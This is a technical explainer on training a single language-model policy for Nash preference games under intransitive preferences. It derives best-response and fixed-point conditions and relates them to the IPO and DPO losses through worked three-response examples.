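# Training a single policy to solve two-policy preference games when preferences are intransitive

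## The preference game and the two policies in it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Raters read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model until it gives the kind of answer that raters pick. The usual method converts these comparisons into a score for every answer and trains the model to score highly. This works only if the raters' choices fit on a single scale, and sometimes they don't. If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences are intransitive and no answer is best. Researchers have therefore treated preference training as a game between two models, in which each earns a point when the rater picks its answer. This game has a solution even when preferences are intransitive. But training two large models against each other is expensive and unreliable, so much of the research concerns ways to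 reach the solution while training only one.

### Policies, comparisons and scores

In this literature a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses: given a prompt, the policy π puts probability π(y) on the response y. Each prompt poses a separate problem of the same form, so formulas usually leave the prompt out. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref, and developers generally want the trained policy to stay near it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons: estimates of what raters prefer may be more accurate on the responses that the reference tends to produce, and the reference may be a policy that developers already know to be safe. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

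KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. If π always gives the same response y, the divergence is log(1/π_ref(y)), which is about 6.9 when π_ref gives y one time in a thousand.

The preference probability P(y beats y′) is the chance that a rater, chosen at random, picks y over y′. The two orders sum to 1, and a response ties with itself at one half. Policies compare by averaging. Draw one response from each, ask a rater, and the expected result is the win rate

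P(π beats π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) P(y beats y′).

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r(y) and assumes that

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard pipeline, fits r to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn a high r without straying far from π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward network but keeps the assumption. On a cycle the assumption fails in two lines:

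If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, then any r that matches these preferences must satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Chaining these gives r(A) > r(A), so no such r exists.

Any other increasing function in place of σ leads to the same contradiction. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann et al., 2024) makes the argument with a cycle of four options. It adds that a reward model trained on such data must still rank one option highest, and that noise in the data determines which one.

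For example, suppose three responses have P(A beats B) = 0.9, P(B beats C) = 0.6 and P(C beats A) = 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each comparison equal the difference between two scores, so they must sum to zero around any loop. Here they sum to log 9 + log 1.5 + log 2.33, or about 3.45.

A score can still be fitted to intransitive preferences, but the resulting ranking depends on how often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the data. If A, B and C are equally common in the data, those averages are 0.57 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B. A gets the top score, so a policy trained only to maximise the score will always answer A, which loses to C 70% of the time. Suppose instead that the data contain three copies of C for every A and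 every B, as could happen when a model keeps paraphrasing one answer. The averages become 0.52 for C, 0.48 for B and 0.46 for A, so A drops from first place to last even though the raters' preferences are unchanged.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's own ranking is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. The first ranks C over A over B, the second B over C over A, and the third A over B over C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a rater drawn at random agrees with each preference in the cycle with probability 2/3. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

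A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities cannot total more than 2 across a group of consistent raters. In the example with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, they total 2.2. If every rater gives fixed answers, at least one in five must therefore agree with all three verdicts, which form a cycle. Individual judges, including language models, do give cyclic verdicts like these. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, trace the problem to two sources. A judge may rank inconsistently on a single criterion, or it may combine several criteria into one verdict. Asking their judge about each criterion separately reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them.

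### The game and its solution

The preference game dispenses with scores. Two players each choose a policy, and a rater compares a response from one with a response from the other. The first player's payoff is P(π beats π′) and the second's is P(π′ beats π). The payoffs always sum to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game. Munos and colleagues take as their target the policy with the best guaranteed win rate,

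π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

That guarantee is exactly one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can copy it and tie. If the opponent commits first, the player who replies can copy the opponent's policy and so get at least one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a constant-sum game with randomised choices, the value is the same whichever player commits first. So some policy must win at least half the time against every other policy, even when its player commits first. This is the Nash policy. If both players adopt it, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

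A policy must randomise, because in a cycle every response loses to some other response. Language models already do this when they sample their responses. A developer doesn't need to keep several models to randomise over, because, as Swamy and colleagues note, a mixture of policies is equivalent to one policy with averaged probabilities.

For the three-response example the Nash policy comes out of simple algebra. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C, and require each response to tie against the mixture. Response A beats B by 0.4 more than an even chance and falls 0.2 short of one against C, so it ties when 0.4b = 0.2c. Response B ties when 0.4a = 0.1c. The solution is b = 2a and c = 4a, which gives (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). The check is a line for each response:

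Against a policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, each option wins half the time. A wins with probability (1/7)(0.5) + (2/7)(0.9) + (4/7)(0.3) = 3.5/7 = 0.5, B with probability (1/7)(0.1) + (2/7)(0.5) + (4/7)(0.6) = 3.5/7 = 0.5, and C with probability (1/7)(0.7) + (2/7)(0.4) + (4/7)(0.5) = 3.5/7 = 0.5.

Any opposing policy is a mixture of A, B and C, so it ties as well. A gets the least probability even though it has the most lopsided victory in the example. This is because each response's weight in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. C gets the most probability because only B beats it, and B loses to A by too much to be worth playing often.

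A policy's exploitability measures how far it is from this ideal. It equals the best opponent's win rate against the policy, minus one half. An opponent's win rate is an average over its responses, so some single response does at least as well as any mixture, and we can find the best opponent by checking responses one at a time.

| | against A | against B | against C | against an even mix | against (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) |
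|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| B's win rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C's win rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Exploitability of the policy named in the column | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |

A has the highest score when the score is fitted to evenly spread data, but always answering A is twice as exploitable as always answering C. Some papers, such as *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), instead report the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching policies. When both players use the same policy, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

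The solution predates language models and has several names. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 as a way to aggregate votes, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984; social choice theorists call it the maximal lottery. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reached it by studying learners that improve through duels between options, such as a search engine that shows a user results from two rankings and records which ones get clicks. Most earlier work on dueling bandits had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption, used the minimax theorem to prove that a solution exists, and named it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always picks it, so replacing scores with the game loses nothing in that case. Duplicating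 an option also doesn't change the total probability the Nash policy gives it. Extra copies of C would split its 4/7 among themselves, whereas the same copies reversed the ranking by average win rate.

### The regularised game

Nothing in the game so far keeps either player near the reference policy. The regularised game adds a charge of τ times the KL divergence for each of them:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

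The opponent's KL penalty has a plus sign because it counts in the first player's favour. A large τ keeps both players close to π_ref, and a small τ lets them approach the original game. The game is still symmetric, copying the opponent still yields a tie, and the value is still one half. The original game can have many solutions when responses tie, but the regularised game always has exactly one. Munos and colleagues prove this from the curvature of the KL term. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, measure exploitability in this regularised game as one half minus the worst regularised win rate. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same objective beyond text, to diffusion models.

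A policy that solves the regularised game can still lose the original game, but only by a bounded margin. Its regularised win rate is at least one half against every opponent π′, and rearranging the formula shows that the opponent's raw win rate can exceed one half by at most τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref). An opponent can therefore win only by diverging from the reference. With three responses and a uniform reference, the divergence is at most log 3, so at τ = 0.1 the opponent's raw win rate exceeds one half by at most 0.11.

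When the policy is restricted, average scores and win rates can rank policies differently, even if the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first twice as often as the second. A policy that gives only the first two responses has an average score of 0.73, while one that always gives the third has a score of 0.69. Yet the policy that always gives the third response wins with probability 50/99 when the two are compared. A KL penalty restricts the policy more softly, but it can lead to the same disagreement.

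### What a second network costs

The obvious way to solve either game is to train two policies against each other. Dudík and colleagues do this with two copies of a bandit algorithm, a method called sparring. Wang and colleagues use two copies of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, feeding the rater's verdict to one and its complement to the other. Both methods come with guarantees, but sparring needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies it chooses among, which rules it out for anything like a language model. Using a pair of neural networks instead causes other problems.

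Memory is one of them. A frozen network needs room only for its weights, while a network in training also needs room for its gradients and optimiser state. Preference training usually holds one frozen network, the reference, and one in training, the policy. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a DPO run on a model of about 30 billion parameters, spread over 16 GPUs. The run took 115 GPU-hours for 14,679 comparisons, more than the 107 GPU-hours of supervised training before it. Several devices ran out of memory when the policy's weights, the optimiser state and the reference weights were all in memory together. The immediate cause was an uneven load across the model's internal sub-networks, so the case does not prove that training even one policy takes too much memory, but it does show how little spare memory there can be. An opponent that also learned would add a second set of gradients and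 optimiser state.

Stability is harder to achieve because each network's improvement changes the other's task. In the three-response example, if one player settles on A, the other learns to answer C, the first then moves to B, the second moves to A, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the well-known instabilities of adversarial training, together with the memory requirements, may explain why dueling methods have seen little practical use. Training the opponent to its best response before every update would at least give the learner a definite target, but Zhang and colleagues consider that infeasible at the scale of current foundation models.

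Training two policies also means tuning two step sizes and a schedule for when each policy updates, with no theoretical guarantee that simple settings will work. Tiapkin and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of regularised two-player training in which the players take alternating steps of unequal size. A developer who followed it would have to tune the ratio between the step sizes, which isn't necessary when training a single policy.

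Researchers have found three ways to avoid the second learner. The simplest is to train the policy to beat a fixed opponent, as identity preference optimisation (IPO) does. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) distinguishes IPO from methods that pose a two-player game for this reason. Fixing the opponent makes training an ordinary optimisation problem, but the resulting policy is a reply to only that opponent. For example, against an even mix of A, B and C, with no KL penalty, the best reply is to always choose A, even though C beats A.

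Another way to solve the game is to let one policy play both sides. Because the game is symmetric, two identical learners that start from the same point face the same losses and so stay identical. Swamy and colleagues use this to prove that a single learner can replace both by playing against its own responses.

The remaining way is to solve for the opponent in closed form. With a KL penalty on the opponent, its best response is a reweighted version of π_ref. Zhang and colleagues substitute this formula into the objective, so only the learner needs training. Their game penalises only the opponent for moving away from π_ref, so its solution need not be the Nash policy of the symmetric regularised game.

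## Lagrange conditions for a best response and for an equilibrium

The reweighting formula holds for either player of the regularised game. It follows in a few lines of calculus from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a constrained maximisation into a set of equations. The method gives the best response to a fixed opponent when applied to one player, and the equation that the Nash policy satisfies when applied to both at once. Methods that train a single policy are ways of solving this equation.

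### The best response to a fixed opponent

Hold the opponent's policy π′ fixed. Its KL charge is then a constant, and the player only has to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) P(y beats π′) − τ Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so the Lagrangian attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( Σ_y π(y) − 1 ).

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

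P(y beats π′) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − τ = λ for every y.

The left side is the gain from putting slightly more probability on y. It must be the same for every response, because otherwise the player could do better by moving probability from a response with a low gain to one with a high gain. Solving for π(y) gives the best response:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π′) / τ ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π′) / τ ).

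The normaliser Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, which fixes the multiplier at λ = τ log Z − τ. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, get the same formula by substituting the win rate for the reward in the known solution of the RLHF objective. This works even when preferences are cyclic, because each response has a single win rate against a fixed opponent.

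The parameter τ sets how strongly win rates affect probabilities. If τ = 0.1 and one response's win rate is 0.1 higher than another's, the odds of the first over the second are e (about 2.7) times their value under the reference. In the three-response example with a uniform reference, the best response to an even mix is to always answer A when there is no penalty, and about (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) when τ = 0.1.

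The derivation could safely ignore the constraint that probabilities be nonnegative. As π(y) approaches zero, the term −τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) grows without limit, so the optimal policy gives positive probability to every response that π_ref can give. Any probability on a response that π_ref never gives makes the divergence infinite, so we can exclude those responses from the problem.

A zero derivative could in principle mark a minimum or a saddle point. It doesn't here, because J is concave: the win rate is linear in π, and the KL divergence, which is convex, enters with a minus sign. Substituting the formula back into J shows this directly. Writing π_BR for the best response,

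J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_BR).

Every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly τ times its divergence from π_BR.

In the example, the best response (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) still loses to C 59.5% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.095, which is worse than the 0.067 of the even mix it was built to beat. In a text-summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a model trained against itself beat a model trained only against the reference in 79% of comparisons judged by a larger language model. The choice of opponent may not explain all of that gap, since the second model also did slightly worse against the reference itself, winning 94% of comparisons versus 98% for the first.

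### A hard limit on divergence

Instead of charging for divergence, a developer can cap it: maximise P(π beats π′) subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ, for some chosen limit κ. This version needs a multiplier for each inequality as well. Call the multiplier on the KL limit τ, for a reason that the equations make plain, and let ν(y) be the multiplier on π(y) ≥ 0. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend Lagrange's method to inequalities:

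| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | P(y beats π′) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − τ − λ + ν(y) = 0 for every y |
| Feasibility | KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ, π(y) ≥ 0, Σ_y π(y) = 1 |
| Signs | τ ≥ 0, ν(y) ≥ 0 |
| Complementary slackness | τ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ ) = 0, ν(y) π(y) = 0 |

Complementary slackness means that a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality. If τ is positive, the policy's KL divergence therefore equals the limit κ. Every π(y) is then positive, for the same reason as before, so every ν(y) is zero and the stationarity condition is the one already solved. The capped problem has the same exponential solution as the penalised one, but the developer now solves for τ instead of choosing it. Raising κ by a small amount raises the best achievable win rate by τ times that amount.

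In the example, a limit of κ = 0.163 against the even mix gives the policy (0.52, 0.10, 0.38), with τ = 0.1. The policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the uniform reference. With any limit above that, the constraint has no effect, the multiplier is zero, and the player always answers A.

In a concave problem, every optimum satisfies the KKT conditions if Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy satisfies the inequalities strictly. When κ > 0, π_ref is such a policy because its divergence from itself is zero. Because the problem is concave, any policy that satisfies the KKT conditions is also optimal. When κ = 0, the only permitted policy is π_ref, which corresponds to an infinite τ.

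The two versions also match when both players face the limit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this in order to carry a guarantee about average user satisfaction from one version to the other. Let π be the Nash policy of the regularised game. Since no opponent gets a regularised win rate above one half against it,

P(π′ beats π) − 1/2 ≤ τ( KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

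If π′ is no further from the reference than π, the right side is zero or negative, and π′ beats π at most half the time even before any penalty. Therefore π also solves the game in which neither player may go further from π_ref than π does. This sharpens the earlier bound on exploitability, because the regularised Nash policy can be beaten only by an opponent further from the reference than it is.

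For the reverse direction, Gölz and colleagues start from a solution of the capped game and obtain the penalty coefficient from the KKT multiplier. Each player's payoff in their game is its win rate minus its loss rate, which doubles payoff differences, so their coefficient equals 2τ. Their proof omits the slackness condition for the KL limit, which the argument doesn't need, and one line gives the opponent's KL penalty the wrong sign. The proof holds once that sign is corrected.

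### The game with no penalty

Without a KL term, nothing keeps probabilities above zero, and the multipliers ν(y) start to matter. The game becomes a linear programme. Let v be the win rate that the player can guarantee:

maximise v
subject to P(π beats y′) ≥ v for every response y′,
Σ_y π(y) = 1 and π(y) ≥ 0.

As with exploitability, it is enough to check single responses y′. Now attach a multiplier q(y′) ≥ 0 to each of the win-rate constraints, and λ and ν(y) to the others as before. The Lagrangian is

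v + Σ_y′ q(y′)( P(π beats y′) − v ) − λ( Σ_y π(y) − 1 ) + Σ_y ν(y) π(y).

Its derivative with respect to v is zero only if the q(y′) sum to 1. They are also non-negative, so the multipliers form a probability distribution over responses, which is to say a policy. The derivative with respect to π(y) gives

P(y beats q) = λ − ν(y) ≤ λ for every y.

No response wins more than λ of the time against q, so the multipliers are the opponent's strategy, which limits the player's win rate to λ. Averaging over the responses each side uses shows that λ = v, and in the preference game both equal one half.

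Complementary slackness then determines which responses can appear. If π(y) is positive, ν(y) is zero, so y must tie with q. Because the game is symmetric, q can be the player's own Nash policy, and the conditions reduce to

P(y beats π) = 1/2 if π(y) > 0, and P(y beats π) ≤ 1/2 if π(y) = 0.

This is why requiring every response to tie gave the right answer, (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), for the three-response example. Suppose a fourth response, D, loses to each of the others 60% of the time. It wins 40% of the time against the mixture, so it stays unused, and its multiplier ν(D) = 0.1 is the win rate the player would lose per unit of probability moved to D. In the regularised game, D would always keep some probability. At τ = 0.1, a response whose win rate is 0.1 below another's has 1/e, or 37%, of the other's probability if the reference policy gives them equal probability.

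*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same best-response conditions to study games whose payoff is a function of the preference probability rather than the probability itself. When such a game is asymmetric, as most are, the multipliers q need not match the player's own policy.

Asymmetry can also arise by accident. Developers usually estimate P(y beats y′) with a trained preference model, and Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee that their probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. For example, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The game that such a model defines may have different solutions for its two players, and then training one policy for both sides has no justification. Developers can restore the sum exactly by querying the model in both orders and averaging P(y beats y′) with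 1 − P(y′ beats y).

### The policy on both sides

In an equilibrium of the regularised game, each player's policy is the best response to the other's. The first player's condition is the exponential formula above. The opponent maximises P(π′ beats π) with the same penalty, so its condition has the same form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π′) / τ )
π′(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π) / τ )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the constant set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The two policies turn out to be identical, so one equation replaces the pair:

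π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π) / τ ).

The policy π now appears on both sides. A solution is a fixed point, a policy that is its own best response. Zhou and colleagues write the equation in terms of logits, the numbers that a network produces before they become probabilities. The policy's logits equal the reference's logits plus each response's win rate divided by τ, up to a shared constant. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes the constant:

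log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) ) = ( P(y beats π) − P(y′ beats π) ) / τ.

Squared preference losses use these differences because computing Z for a language model would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible.

A solution exists because the regularised payoff is concave in the player's own policy and convex in the opponent's, which is what Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 requires. For uniqueness, Munos and colleagues use a general result about concave games, but with a single policy the argument is short enough to give in full. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting,

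log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = ( P(y beats π₁) − P(y beats π₂) ) / τ + constant.

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over y. The constant disappears because both policies sum to 1. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The right side becomes

( P(π₁ beats π₁) − P(π₁ beats π₂) − P(π₂ beats π₁) + P(π₂ beats π₂) ) / τ.

The first and last terms are one half each, and the middle two add up to 1, so the total is zero. Two KL divergences can sum to zero only if both are zero, so π₁ and π₂ are the same policy. Applying the same steps to the conditions for π and π′ shows that the two players' policies are also the same. The proof does not assume transitive preferences and holds for any positive τ.

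Zhou and colleagues call this solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from a 1995 paper by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. McKelvey and Palfrey were modeling people in laboratory games, who tend to choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. In the most common version of their model, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected payoff, which is calculated with the other players' errors included. The fixed-point equation here is the same when π_ref is uniform, with 1/τ as the constant. The randomness here results from a penalty that the developer imposes, rather than from mistakes as in McKelvey and Palfrey's model.

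The equation also gives a measure of how far a policy is from the regularised solution. Any policy has a regularised win rate of one half against a copy of itself. The identity for J(π) then implies that the best opponent's regularised win rate against π exceeds one half by τ KL(π ‖ π_BR), where π_BR is now the best response to π. This excess is zero only at the fixed point, and is 0.021 for the even mix in the example at τ = 0.1.

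Repeatedly replacing the policy with its best response may not reach the fixed point, even when that point is unique. In the example at τ = 0.1, starting from the even mix, the most likely answer goes from A to C and back to A, and the process never converges.

### What the penalty costs

With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the fixed point of the example is (0.28, 0.20, 0.52). The win rates against it are 0.475 for A, 0.440 for B and 0.536 for C, and substituting them into the formula gives the same policy. Always answering C beats this regularised Nash policy about 53.6% of the time, so the policy's exploitability in the original game is 0.036, even though it solves the regularised game exactly.

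The fixed-point equation shows where this loss comes from. Taking logarithms and averaging over π to eliminate Z gives

P(y beats π) − 1/2 = τ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

The response that does best against the policy is the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference. Raising the probability of C further would increase the policy's win rate, but the added penalty would outweigh the gain. In the unregularised game, the player would keep adding C until C no longer had an advantage.

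| τ | Policy (A, B, C) | Best single response against it | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | A | 0.567 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | A | 0.551 |
| 0.1 | (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) | C | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | (0.15, 0.27, 0.58) | C | 0.504 |
| approaching 0 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) | all tie | 0.500 |

When τ is large, the policy barely moves from π_ref, and the exponential is close to a straight line:

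π(y) ≈ π_ref(y) ( 1 + ( P(y beats π_ref) − 1/2 ) / τ ).

Under a heavy penalty, each response gains or loses probability according to its average win rate against the reference. A score fitted to data from the reference would rank the responses the same way, so the game favours A, as the score does. The cycle affects the policy only as τ falls and the policy's own choices start to change the win rates. At τ = 0.1, B has a lower probability than under either the reference or the Nash policy, so the path between them isn't direct.

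As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches a solution of the original game. If there are several, it approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. To see why, let π* be any Nash policy of the original game. The regularised solution wins at most half the time against π*, but its regularised win rate against π* must be at least one half, so its KL penalty can't exceed that of π*. This holds for every π* and every τ, so it also holds in the limit.

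How small τ must be depends on the reference. Suppose π_ref answers C one time in a thousand and splits the rest evenly between A and B. At τ = 0.1, the fixed point answers A about 97% of the time and C about 1%, which is more than twelve times C's reference probability. Always answering C beats this policy 69% of the time, a margin of 0.19 over an even win rate, compared with 0.036 for a uniform reference at the same τ. Lowering τ to 0.01 raises C's probability to 57% and reduces the win rate of always answering C to 53%.

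Language models are closer to this second case, because any particular long answer has a very small probability under the reference. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 for their summarisation models and chose 0.008. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 in win rate multiplies the odds between two summaries by about 270,000, which can make an answer likely even if the reference rarely gives it. An error of 0.01 in an estimated win rate changes those odds by a factor of 3.5.

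## A squared loss that trains one policy against a fixed opponent

The best-response formula can't be used directly as a training target, because its normaliser Z sums over every possible response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, avoid this problem with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits the best-response condition by least squares. Their fixed opponent is the data policy μ, which produced the responses that raters compared. Training then becomes regression on a stored dataset, with one learning policy and a frozen reference.

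### From the best-response condition to a loss

Let w(y) = P(y beats μ) be the average win rate of response y against the data. When every response is equally common in the data, this is, up to scaling, the Borda score of voting theory. The best response to μ is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w(y) / τ ) / Z.

As with the fixed-point equation, subtracting the logarithms for two responses y and y′ cancels log Z:

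h(y, y′) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / τ, where h(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) ).

Computing h takes four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, and a language model can supply each of them in a single pass over the text. An arbitrary policy will violate the equation for some pairs. IPO squares the violation and averages it over pairs drawn independently from μ:

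L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y′) − ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / τ )² ].

The best response makes every term zero, so it minimises L. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that there is no other minimum, local or global, if μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits and is flat only when the same constant is added to all of them, which leaves the policy unchanged. The proof applies when each response has its own logit, but a neural network shares its weights across responses, so its loss may have other minima.

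### One label in place of two win rates

Estimating w(y) directly would take many comparisons for each response, and a typical dataset has one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore replace the whole difference w(y) − w(y′) with a single label I, which is 1 if the rater picked y and 0 if the rater picked y′:

E[ ( h(y, y′) − I / τ )² ].

Averaged over all pairs, the two losses differ by a constant, even though their targets may not match for a particular pair. The label's mean is P(y beats y′), which is 0.9 for A against B in the three-response example, while the difference in their average win rates under evenly spread data is only 0.167.

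To see this, write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that h(y, y′) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), and expand both squares. The h² terms are identical and the squared targets don't involve π, which leaves only the cross terms to compare. With the win rates, the cross term is

E[ ( ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) )( w(y) − w(y′) ) ] = 2 E[ ℓ(y) w(y) ] − 2 E[ ℓ(y) ] E[ w(y) ] = E[ ℓ(y)( 2w(y) − 1 ) ].

The last step holds because μ ties with itself, so the average of w is one half. With the label, it is

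E[ ( ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) ) I ] = E[ ℓ(y) w(y) ] − E[ ℓ(y′)( 1 − w(y′) ) ] = E[ ℓ(y)( 2w(y) − 1 ) ].

Here, averaging the label over y′ with y fixed gives w(y), and averaging over y with y′ fixed gives 1 − w(y′). The two losses therefore have equal cross terms and the same minimiser.

Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders. With the preferred response y_w first, the target for h is 1/τ; with the rejected response y_l first, it is 0. The average of the two squares is

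½( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/τ )² + ½ h(y_w, y_l)² = ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant gives the loss that developers use:

L_IPO(π) = E over recorded comparisons of ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a single recorded preference pulls the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one toward about 148 (e⁵) times their value under the reference. If h(y, y′) is already above 5, the loss pulls it back down. If 60% of raters pick y over y′, then 60% of the labels pull h(y, y′) toward 5 and 40% pull it toward −5, and the average loss for the pair is smallest at 1. In general, the labels for a pair pull h(y, y′) toward ( P(y beats y′) − 1/2 ) / τ, which is the margin of the comparison divided by τ. When preferences cycle, the policy can't match every margin, and least squares finds the closest fit.

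### Which comparisons the data must contain

The proof used the independence of y and y′ in both cross terms. If some pairs appear in the data more often than they would under independent sampling, the loss is still a least-squares fit to the margins, but the fitted scores may no longer be average win rates against any opponent.

Suppose raters compare A with B and B with C, equally often, but never C with A. The policy can then match both margins exactly, so the data show no sign of a cycle. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference, the trained policy answers A about 98% of the time, and C beats its answer in 69% of comparisons. A makes up a quarter of the responses in this dataset, B half and C a quarter. If the two responses in each pair were drawn independently in those proportions, some pairs would compare C with A, and the trained policy would answer A 75% of the time.

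A developer could create such a gap by generating several answers to each prompt and sending raters only the two that an existing model scores highest and lowest. But discarding pairs of identical responses does no harm, because h is zero for those pairs under every policy.

Coverage also matters, because infinitely many policies can minimise the loss when a response never appears in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of them missing, where the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. If C is the missing response and A and B are equally common, any policy that gives A 54.6 times the probability of B is optimal at τ = 0.1, whether it answers C never or 90% of the time. The true best response to this data policy answers C 18% of the time. Gradient descent from the uniform reference, with one logit per response, leaves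 C's logit unchanged and ends with a policy that answers C 12% of the time.

Any stored dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could give. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the rest, whose probabilities depend on where training starts and how the network generalises.

### How DPO arrives at a similar loss

Direct preference optimisation starts from the same exponential formula, with a reward r(y) where IPO has a win rate. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write out the steps. First, solve the formula for the reward:

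r(y) = τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ log Z.

Then substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. The normaliser cancels here too, which gives P(y beats y′) = σ( τ h(y, y′) ). Finally, choose the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely, by minimising

L_DPO(π) = E over recorded comparisons of −log σ( τ h(y_w, y_l) ).

Both methods therefore train on the same quantity, h. DPO's derivation assumes that preferences come from a score, but IPO's does not need this assumption because w(y) exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

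Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put both methods into one family, whose members maximise the average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ), with y from the policy and y′ from μ, minus τ times the KL divergence. Setting Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ) gives the same optimum as DPO when Bradley–Terry holds. Setting Ψ(q) = q, the identity function, gives IPO, which is named after it. The log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1, so under DPO a response that always wins gets an infinite reward, which no finite τ can offset. Under IPO the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most 1/τ. This bound matters most when labels are few or noisy.

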